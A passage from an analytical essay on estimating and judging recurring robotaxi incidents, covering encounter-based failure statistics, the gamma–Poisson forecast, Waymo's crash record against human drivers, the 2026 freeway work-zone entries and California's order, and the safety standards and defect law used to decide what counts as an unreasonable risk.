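Outside statistics can help estimate how often vehicles encounter a hazard per mile. Suppose a metropolitan area has 100 incidents a day in which an emergency vehicle blocks a lane. If each lasts half an hour and 1,000 vehicles an hour approach in that lane, there are 50,000 encounters a day. If vehicles in the area travel a total of 50 million miles a day, that is one encounter per 1,000 miles. The calculation assumes that robotaxis drive in the same places and at the same times as other traffic. A service that is busiest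 late on Saturday nights may come across more crash scenes.

### Failures per frame and failures per encounter

Suppose a stopped fire truck is in view for eight seconds, and a perception model examines two video frames a second, or 16 in all. In testing, the model misses the truck in 10 percent of frames. The developer needs to know in what share of encounters the car will fail to brake, but can't calculate that from the per-frame miss rate alone.

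Misses are not independent, because their causes, such as glare or an unusual angle, last for many frames. If misses were independent, a model that misses the truck in 10 percent of frames would have a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of missing it in all 16. If the model instead misses every frame in one encounter out of ten and none in the other nine, it still misses 10 percent of frames, but it fails in 10 percent of encounters.

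The failure rate per encounter can be higher than the rate per frame. Suppose the car brakes too late whenever the model misses the truck for six frames in a row, or three seconds. With 16 frames per encounter, a 10 percent miss rate means an average of 1.6 missed frames. If the misses always came in runs of six, the car would brake too late in 27 percent of encounters.

Caesar and colleagues introduced a measure called longest gap duration, the longest time for which a tracking program loses an object. If the program never finds the object, the whole time in view counts as the gap. In their tests, the tracker that used MonoDIS, a camera-based detector, had a much lower overall tracking score than the best laser-based tracker, 4.5 percent against 17.9. It also lost track of objects more often, but its longest gaps were shorter. A developer worried about a vehicle hitting a stopped truck might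 therefore prefer the MonoDIS tracker despite its lower score.

Waymo's dataset doesn't provide a failure rate either. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how close its path comes to a highly rated one. A model scores at least 4, however bad its path. The best entry that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail averaged 7.99. Every path could have scored about 8, or two-thirds could have scored 10 and the rest 4.

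The test also starts late in the scene. Raters chose a moment when the recorded vehicle had already begun to react, and the model receives the vehicle's last four seconds of motion. If the vehicle was already braking, the model may not have had to detect the hazard itself. The model only outputs a path, which is never driven, so the test can't show whether the model would have recovered from a small error or made it worse.

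To forecast incidents, a developer needs the result of each whole encounter, from when the hazard first becomes visible until the car has passed it or stopped. The developer also has to define failure by how the car drives, because losing track of a truck for half a second may do no harm, and a car that detects the truck perfectly can still choose a bad path around it.

### The calculation from start to finish

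The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the encounter and the failure precisely enough that two analysts would count the same ones.
2. Estimate encounters per mile from representative logs, outside statistics or a reweighted test set.
3. Estimate the share of encounters that end in failure, and an upper limit on it.
4. Multiply both by the miles that the fleet will drive.
5. Add an allowance for hazards that nobody has seen yet.
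6. State the result as a range before the launch.
7. Compare the range with what happens, and revise it.

This example returns to the stopped emergency vehicle, and its numbers are still hypothetical. An encounter begins when the emergency vehicle is in the car's lane and the car would hit it unless it braked or changed lanes. A failure is an encounter in which the car brakes too late to stop comfortably or swerves toward other traffic. Only some failures will be collisions.

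A fleet that encounters a hazard once per 1,000 miles and drives 200 million miles a year will encounter it 200,000 times a year. Suppose the software has handled 300 test encounters without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure probability could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 percent, which would mean up to 2,000 failures a year.

| Test encounters without a failure | Upper limit on failures per encounter | Upper limit on failures a year | Ordinary driving needed to meet that many |
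|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 300,000 miles |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 3 million miles |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 30 | 20 million miles |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 | 600 million miles |

The last two rows match the limits that a clean record of 20 million or 600 million miles gives directly. If test cars meet the hazard only by chance, counting encounters instead of miles has no advantage. It helps when the developer can collect encounters faster than ordinary driving would, or wants to apply a result to a city where the hazard is more common.

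The 300 encounters also have to be different from one another. If they came from driving past the same 30 parked fire trucks ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 encounters, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises toward 10 percent, or 20,000 failures a year.

A failure forecast must also reflect the mix of conditions on the road. Suppose the software had no failures in 240 daytime encounters and three in 60 at night, for a raw failure rate of 1 percent. If half of the encounters on the road happen at night, the correct average is 2.5 percent, so the forecast for 200,000 encounters a year is 5,000 failures instead of 2,000. The difference between day and night can be large. Three detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested had average precision 36 to 58 percent lower on nuScenes' night scenes than on the whole validation set.

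The encounter rate is also uncertain. Based on the sampling weights, it ranges from one every 1,370 miles to one every 450 miles, so the fleet would have between 146,000 and 444,000 encounters. At a failure probability of 1 percent, the upper figure gives 4,400 failures. This estimate combines the unfavorable limits for encounter rate and failure probability, so the chance that the true number is higher is smaller than either limit alone suggests.

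The allowance for unseen hazards applies to the fleet's total expected incidents, not to any one hazard. If three hazards occurred exactly once each in 20 million test miles, the Good–Turing estimate for the fleet is about 30 further incidents a year from hazards that never appeared in testing. A developer that omits this allowance is assuming that unseen hazards will cause no incidents.

### A forecast with a range

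An upper limit is useful for deciding whether to launch, but a company planning its staffing needs an expected number of incidents and some idea of how wrong that number could be. The gamma–Poisson model, which Morton and colleagues use to schedule road tests, provides both.

The model treats the incident rate as unknown and describes the forecaster's belief about it with a gamma distribution, a curve that covers all positive rates. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape. They work as if the forecaster had already seen a incidents in b miles. After k incidents in T test miles, the new values are a + k and b + T. For M further miles:

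expected incidents = (a + k) × M ÷ (b + T)

variance = expected incidents × (1 + M ÷ (b + T))

The ordinary Poisson model lacks the second term in the brackets. This term is needed because one unknown rate applies to all M miles. If the rate is higher than the forecaster thinks, it is higher for the entire year, so the errors don't cancel out. The term grows with the ratio of the miles ahead to the miles of evidence.

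Suppose the forecaster's prior belief carries the same weight as observing one incident in 10 million miles, and she then observes two incidents in a test of 20 million miles. Together these are equivalent to three incidents in 30 million miles, so she should expect 20 in the next 200 million miles, as in the earlier examples. But because she doesn't know the rate exactly, the variance is 153 instead of 20, and the 95 percent range is 3 to 50 incidents instead of 12 to 29.

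The difference is larger still for the chance of a year with no incidents:

P(no incidents) = ((b + T) ÷ (b + T + M))^(a + k)

The chance of a first year without incidents is about 1 in 450, compared with 1 in 500 million if the rate were known. The chance is higher here because the true rate may be well below the estimate, but such a year would still be surprising.

Morton and colleagues' formula for the number of incidents in several further tests has the correct average but too little spread, because it implicitly draws a new rate for each test and the high and low rates average out. For a fleet running one version of the software, it is more natural to assume a single shared rate. If incidents also cluster, the predicted range must be wider still.

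The weakest part of the model is the choice of a and b. Suppose the 20-million-mile test had no incidents. A forecaster whose prior was equivalent to seeing one incident in 10 million miles would expect 6.7 incidents in the fleet's first year. Another forecaster, using the same test but a prior equivalent to one incident in 100 million miles, would expect 1.7. The gamma distribution is also one of the convenient priors that Zhao and colleagues warn about. The forecaster should at least show the result for several priors and explain the basis for each.

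### What can narrow the range

A developer with 300 test encounters would have to drive 600 million miles to collect the rest. Several other sources of evidence are faster, but each adds an assumption that the developer has to defend.

Engineers can park a fire truck on a closed track and send cars toward it all day. If the cars complete 3,000 varied approaches without a failure, the upper limit on the fleet's failures falls from 2,000 a year, based on the original 300 road encounters, to 200. This assumes that the staged encounters are as difficult as the real ones. Suppose one road encounter in ten involves something the track can't reproduce, such as heavy spray or smoke from a burning car. The fleet will have 20,000 of those a year. Only about 30 of the original 300 road encounters were of this kind, so the upper limit on their failure rate is 10 percent, or 2,000 failures a year. More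 track runs won't lower that limit. Track testing is also slow when the limit must be very low. At five minutes per approach, 600,000 approaches would keep one track busy around the clock for nearly six years.

**Reweighted simulation.** Engineers can make dangerous circumstances much more common in a simulator than on the road, then correct for the difference with weights, as with sampling. Suppose another vehicle hides the fire truck until the last three seconds in one of every 1,000 real encounters. The engineers simulate 5,000 of these encounters, and the car fails in 250, or 5 percent. Weighted by their real frequency, such encounters add 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate, or 10 failures a year. If the real frequency is one in 200, they add 50 failures a year. The estimate also depends on whether the simulated sensors and drivers behave like real ones, and reweighting can't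 correct the error if they don't.

The method gets less reliable as engineers change more circumstances at once. Liu and Feng note that its variance could grow exponentially with the number of variables. Making a circumstance more common gives the simulated runs unequal weights, which reduces the useful information in them. If each such change removed a third of the remaining information, a run with ten changes would provide about 1/58 as much as an ordinary run, and one with 30 changes would provide about 1/190,000 as much.

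Near misses are more common than collisions, so their rate is easier to measure. Suppose a 20-million-mile test has no collisions with stopped emergency vehicles but 40 near misses. If one near miss in 50 would turn into a collision, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year should expect 8 collisions a year. Random variation in the near-miss count gives a range of about 6 to 11. Uncertainty about the ratio of near misses to collisions is a much larger source of error. If the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 1 to 200 to 1, the forecast ranges from 20 collisions down to 2. A software update can also change the ratio. Better emergency braking turns some collisions into near misses, so near misses could become more common while the car gets safer.

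Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues consider disengagement forecasts useful for planning but argue against basing safety decisions directly on the trend in disengagements.

A company can also stage its rollout, launching with a small fleet and enlarging it only if incidents stay within the forecast. This provides the most realistic evidence because the cars meet real hazards in service, but it exposes the public to risk while the company gathers that evidence.

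A developer can use the rule of three to choose the size of each stage. If a hazard has caused no incidents so far, and the next stage covers as many miles as have already been driven, the upper limit for that stage is three incidents. A developer with 20 million clean miles could plan stages of 20, 40, 80 and 160 million miles, with a limit of three in each as long as the record stays clean. If it went straight to a stage of 200 million miles, the limit would be 30.

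Waymo's total mileage in its four older areas rose by about 54 percent in the first half of 2026, which is less than doubling. For a hazard that had caused no incidents before 2026, the upper limit on expected incidents in those six months was 1.6, assuming Waymo's software updates did not affect the hazard.

Deploying in stages also limits the damage if the forecast is wrong. If the true rate is 0.5 incidents per million miles instead of 0.1, a first stage of 20 million miles would have about 10 incidents instead of the expected two. The company could stop then, rather than discover the error after 100 incidents in a full year.

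Morton and colleagues' scheduling model includes a related rule for deciding whether more driving is worthwhile. The manufacturer receives a reward for showing that its system is safe enough and a penalty for each hazardous event. In the one-step-ahead version, the next batch of testing should never be so long that the expected penalties exceed the reward. If the reward equals the penalty for five hazardous events, and the rate so far is one per 10 million miles, the next batch should be no longer than 50 million miles. Someone has to set the size of the reward relative to the penalty, and people outside the company may well set it differently than the manufacturer would.

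A staged rollout assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones, but companies often start in easier places. If stopped emergency vehicles come up once in 5,000 miles in the first city and once in 500 miles in the next, the rate of incidents involving them would rise tenfold per mile with no change in the software. The developer can predict that increase by multiplying the first city's failure rate per encounter by the second city's encounter rate. This calculation would miss any change in the failure rate per encounter, which could occur if, for example, fire crews in the second city park their trucks at an angle across two lanes.

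Software updates between stages are the other difficulty. Zhao and colleagues offer one argument for still treating the overall rate as roughly constant. If a simple backup system catches most of the learned software's errors, the overall rate depends largely on the backup, which engineers leave unchanged when they retrain the learned software. They call this only a first approximation, because retrained software makes different errors, which the backup may not catch as reliably.

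### Comparing the forecast with what happens

After the launch, the gamma–Poisson model makes it easy to revise the forecast. The forecaster who expected 20 incidents in 200 million miles expected 5 in the first 50 million. If there were 9 instead, she might have started looking for a new fault had she treated the rate as known, because the chance of 9 or more would have been 7 percent. With her uncertainty about the rate included, the chance was 16 percent, so 9 incidents are not very surprising.

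She should still revise the forecast. The old and new data together show 12 incidents in 80 million miles, or 0.15 per million. For the remaining 150 million miles of the year, she should now expect about 23 incidents, with a range of 9 to 40. This raises the forecast for the full year from 20 to about 32. If the software is updated before the year ends, she would need to revise the forecast again.

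The comparison works only if the forecast and the count use the same definition of an incident. If the developer forecast 20 incidents but the company recorded only collisions, which make up one incident in five, the records would show about four, and the cars would seem to have done five times better than predicted. Writing down the definition before the launch prevents this and stops anyone from deciding afterward that an awkward incident doesn't count.

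A single hazard is a weak test of the forecasting method, because a range as wide as 3 to 50 incidents is likely to contain the result even if the method is poor. A developer that makes separate forecasts for 40 hazards can count how many results fall within their 95 percent ranges, which should be about 38. If only 30 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the developer should widen its ranges for the next city before launching there.

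## When recurring incidents count as an unreasonable risk

A forecast of 20 incidents a year isn't enough to decide whether a fleet should be on the road. A company can argue that the incidents recur only because the fleet drives so many miles. If human drivers would have 100 such incidents over the same 200 million miles, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers would add 80 incidents a year. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

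An automated vehicle meets the standard engineers call positive risk balance if it is safer than a human-driven one, usually judged by the death rate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives this definition and notes that no criterion for "safe enough" is universally accepted.

The argument also depends on robotaxi miles replacing human-driven miles. If robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, as Waymo reports, five robotaxi miles still result in fewer injury crashes than one human-driven mile, so the empty driving between passengers doesn't cancel the benefit. But this comparison doesn't apply to a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus, because, as Koopman and Widen point out, mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars.

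### Waymo's record against human drivers

The table compares Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts come from Waymo's published totals and rates and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The ranges are 95 percent Poisson intervals, which treat the human figure as exact.

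| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
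| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, they found reductions of 92 percent for pedestrians, 82 percent for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 percent at intersections. The results have barely changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

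Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because, by a federal estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

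The independent IIHS study used different methods and reached a similar conclusion about crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 through 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate was 68 percent lower, with a Poisson range of about 60 to 76 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

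The results varied by city. IIHS found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. Waymo's own page lists a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property.

Average drivers are a low standard in one respect, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. To calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody records that. The closest substitute is an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles. It compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars, and found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer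 bodily-injury claims. Waymo's newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

An academic quoted in Northeastern Global News (2025) said of automated vehicles that it is "a leap to say they're safer than humans." That now looks too skeptical for injury crashes on city streets, but it is more reasonable for deaths. Zipper (2026) expresses doubt in his title, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* criticizes the industry for claiming success before it has driven enough miles to be statistically confident about deaths.

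Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND's test requires. The large reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but it is indirect evidence.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because the company had too few freeway miles to compare. The reductions in the table therefore don't apply to the roads where its cars entered closed work zones.

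### How Waymo used comparisons in its filings

Comparison with human drivers has come up in at least two of Waymo's recalls. According to the gates-and-chains filing that NHTSA published, Waymo had "ongoing discussions" with the agency during the investigation about how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles. The filing doesn't include either side's arguments. After those discussions, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall anyway, to meet the company's reporting obligations.

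The school-bus case followed a similar course. When Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the hotfix on October 30, 2025, it also began analyzing the comparative risk. The Safety Board then reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided on December 2 to conduct a recall. Waymo's filing doesn't give the human rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars were better or worse than human drivers. Either they were better and the board evidently didn't think that was enough to avoid a recall, or they were worse and Waymo's overall injury record was no guide to how its cars behaved around school buses.

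### What an average can hide

Waymo's injury total is so far below the human benchmark that a serious new danger to one group, such as people who work in freeway closures, could leave the comparison almost unchanged. If the fleet had also injured 20 of these workers over the 271.3 million miles, its injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 203, and the reduction would have fallen from 82 percent to 80.

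In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman therefore wants to judge each situation separately. A human driver couldn't get out of a ticket for passing a school bus by pointing to an otherwise excellent record. His standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. He doesn't ask for perfection, but if a robotaxi can't handle a clear-cut situation that such a driver would easily manage, he wants the company to exclude that situation from the operating domain until the robotaxi can handle it.

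Koopman supports this with figures from Austin, where school bus cameras record illegal passing. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo, which had about 200 cars. That is 12 violations per 100 Waymo cars, compared with his estimate of roughly 1 per 100 human-driven cars.

The same cameras recorded both groups, which strengthens the comparison, but a robotaxi drives much farther than a private car. If each Waymo covers 50,000 miles a year and each private car 12,000, the gap shrinks from about tenfold per vehicle to between two- and threefold per mile. It could shrink further or widen depending on how often each group encounters stopped school buses, and nobody has published that data. The figures suggest that Waymo was doing worse than human drivers at this task, but they don't establish by how much.

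Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98 percent of ticketed drivers didn't get a second ticket in the semester, which he takes as a sign that people learn from tickets. This is weak evidence, because if 1 percent of cars got a ticket at random, more than 99 percent of the ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first.

Average safety can also improve while some people face more risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis in their place would kill 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50 a year, even though 10 more pedestrians would die. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists this kind of risk transfer as one reason "safer than a human driver" isn't a sufficient standard.

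In the injury data published so far, crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as injury crashes overall. The data are too coarse to check smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a bus. Location matters too. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Fire crews are also unusually busy there, so the cars may have encountered them more often rather than been more likely to fail in each encounter, but residents bear the consequences in either case.

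The last part of Koopman's case is that a first incident may be bad luck, but if the same failure continues after the company has announced a fix, the company is knowingly exposing people to it. An excellent record elsewhere doesn't make that exposure necessary. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counts flooded roads, school buses and freeway work zones as three cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents.

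### Freeway work zones: a low rate and a clear pattern

The work-zone entries of spring 2026 are a good test of both arguments. Waymo said that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). That makes about 380,000 encounters over the 38 days in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones 13 times, or one failure in 29,000. A motorist who met two construction zones a week and failed at that rate would drive into a closed one about once in 280 years. None of the 13 entries injured anyone.

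But most of those 10,000 daily encounters were probably on city streets, where a lane closure looks different and traffic moves more slowly. If 1 percent were freeway closures of the kind the cars drove into, there were only 3,800 relevant encounters, and the failure rate was 1 in 290. The same motorist would then enter a closed freeway work zone about every three years, which few careful drivers do. The 1 percent figure is invented, and Waymo has not published the real one.

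The absence of injuries is also weak evidence with so few entries. By the rule of three, 13 entries without an injury are consistent with an injury rate as high as 23 percent per entry, and that limit is too low because the entries are clustered.

Supporting the scale argument for this hazard would require the rate at which human drivers enter the same kinds of closures. Without that rate, the only comparison available is Waymo's record on city streets, not freeways. Koopman's argument requires less data. By the evening of April 19, Waymo had seen six entries, so it could foresee more, and it had an obvious way to prevent them, which was to stay off freeways. It restricted freeway driving but later relaxed the restrictions, and seven more cars entered a closure on May 18.

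Koopman thinks a company that put safety first would have considered a stand-down after the single work-zone entry on April 11. That is debatable, because a company that suspended service after every unusual event could rarely operate. The case for a stand-down was much stronger after five entries in one day. Even then, the entries were not a reason to stop service on city streets, where the evidence in Waymo's favor is good.

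### The American defect test

The test under US law is whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, not whether the vehicle is safer than average. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about wheels that broke on pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a component is defective if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. Failures caused by misuse also count if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

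The court set no numerical threshold for a "significant" number of failures. The number must be more than trivial, and whether it is significant depends on how often the component fails, how often comparable components fail and how much safety depends on the component. The government doesn't have to prove what caused the failures. This matters for machine-learned software because its engineers may not be able to explain a particular mistake.

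The test allows comparisons, but a wheel is most naturally compared with other wheels. Software that enters closed work zones might best be compared with another company's software, or with a human driver at the same work zones. The average human crash rate across all situations is a less direct comparison. A manufacturer has to recall a car model with a defective airbag even if the model has an excellent overall crash record.

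In a 1977 case about carburetors that caused engine fires, the same court held that the government needn't wait for serious injuries. A defect is related to safety if it creates a severe hazard and some failures are bound to happen in the future. A forecast of expected incidents is therefore relevant to the legal argument, and a record without injuries is not a complete defense.

NHTSA weighs the same factors without a formula. Its 2016 guidance on automated safety technologies lists the likelihood of harm, the potential frequency and the severity. Under that guidance, a low frequency may carry less weight when the possible harm is substantial. A rate of one incident in 10 million miles might not matter for scratched bumpers but might matter for cars driving at speed toward a road crew.

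According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA usually looks for a specific behavior or design fault that it can link to a pattern of losses, and hasn't historically considered whether the vehicle as a whole is safer than a human driver. The Autopilot recall fits this description, since the crashes had a common theme rather than a single technical cause. In a later presentation, Koopman (2024) proposed expanding the definition of risk to include the probability of a "pattern of losses" as well as that of a single loss.

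### California's freeway order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided on similar grounds. Its order of November 11, 2026, bars Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones," as quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The agency noted that workers and equipment were present, and that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

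The DMV's public explanation includes no incident rate and no comparison with human drivers. The recurrence matters mainly because it followed attempted fixes. An incident count alone may reflect only mileage, but incidents that continue after a fix are direct evidence of how well the fix worked, even if the rate per mile has fallen.

The order has no end date and will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't published a required number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. If the DMV wanted 95 percent confidence that Waymo's cars would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure, and more if it counted several cars at one closure as separate encounters.

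Waymo replied that the encounters on US Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions," according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, although the order applies only in California. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents." That is hard to accept as a description of the hazard after 13 entries in the spring and more in the fall, though it may be fair if it means very few rides were affected.

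The order restricts only part of the service, and Waymo still provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The restriction fits the evidence fairly well, because Waymo can keep operating where comparisons with human drivers favor it, but not where a known failure has recurred and no such comparison exists.

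The order has a drawback that the DMV left out of its explanation. Some passengers will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, and others will ride a robotaxi on city streets, where there are more intersections and pedestrians. Working out whether the order reduces injuries overall would require a crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving.

### What the safety standards require after release

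The main industry standards also don't specify which risks are unreasonable. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in cars, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts." According to Koopman and Widen, engineers usually identify hazards one at a time and reduce each until its risk is acceptable. Nothing explicitly requires them to add up the risks that remain. If a vehicle design had 1,000 hazards, each causing an acceptable 0.1 incidents a year across the fleet, the fleet would have 100 incidents a year.

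ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when software misreads a line of cones. The standard asks developers to reduce unknown hazardous situations before release until the remaining risk is reasonable. After release, it asks them to monitor vehicles in service for hazards they missed, reassess the risk and act if it is no longer acceptable. This monitoring should pick up recurring incidents.

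UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to addressing the total risk across a fleet. It recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, and it counts property damage and harm to animals as losses. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its operating domain. The developer also has to choose measurements that would show after release if part of the argument is wrong.

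For example, a developer might claim that its cars will enter no more than one closed work zone per 100 million miles. If five cars do so in one day, the claim is almost certainly false, and the developer has to correct the software, the operating domain or the argument. It can't excuse the failure by citing fewer collisions at intersections, unless its safety case allows that trade-off. UL 4600 gives the developer considerable freedom to define "safe," so the result depends on who checks the safety case.

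Waymo uses a safety case, and treats its comparison with human drivers as a check, after deployment, on whether its release process works. It states that the comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that new failures undermine the comparison even as a check on the release process, because older software drove many of the miles it includes.

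A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, intended for adoption in June 2026, also relies on process rather than a single number. It combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service.

### Turning Europe's hourly limit into a yearly count

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

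An hourly limit becomes a yearly count once the fleet's size and speed are known:

expected deaths a year = limit per hour × miles a year ÷ average speed

A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year at an average of 20 mph operates for 10 million hours, so it could cause one death a year and still meet the suggested limit. The table shows how this yearly number grows with the fleet, again assuming each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year.

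| Limit on deaths | 400 vehicles (1 million hours a year) | 4,000 vehicles (10 million) | 40,000 vehicles (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million hours | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 per billion hours | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At 20 mph, the European figure works out to one death per 200 million miles, about half the American human rate that RAND used. At 60 mph, it is one per 600 million miles. An hourly limit is therefore three times stricter per mile on a freeway than in the city.

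The limit covers all hazards combined, so an analyst can calculate how much of it one hazard uses. Thirteen work-zone entries in 38 days amount to about 125 a year. If 1 entry in 1,000 killed a worker, these entries would cause an average of 0.12 deaths a year, an eighth of the limit. If 1 in 100 did, they would cause an average of 1.2 deaths a year and exceed the limit on their own. Nobody knows the true ratio, and 13 entries without a death are consistent with either.

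Proving compliance from driving alone would take the fleet of 4,000 three years, because the rule of three requires 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at 20 mph. A regulator can also set separate limits for less severe outcomes, such as injuries or entries into a closed lane, which occur often enough to measure sooner.

### How aviation counts both

A limit on risk per hour protects each passenger equally, but it allows the number of deaths to grow with the fleet. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) discovers a safety problem in an airliner already in service, it estimates both the risk per flight hour to a person on board and the number of accidents to expect across the whole fleet if nobody fixes the problem, and either estimate can justify action.

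The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the second figure matters. After a Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the flight-control software.

Suppose the fleet had 4,800 airplanes and each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would mean one per roughly 29 million flight hours, so the risk on a two-hour flight would be about 1 in 14 million. A passenger might well accept that risk, but a regulator who expected a single known fault to cause a crash every two years could not.

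The FAA treated the fault as unsafe but let the airplanes keep flying with revised instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The revised instructions depended on crews recognizing the fault and reacting correctly within seconds, much as a Level 2 car depends on its driver.
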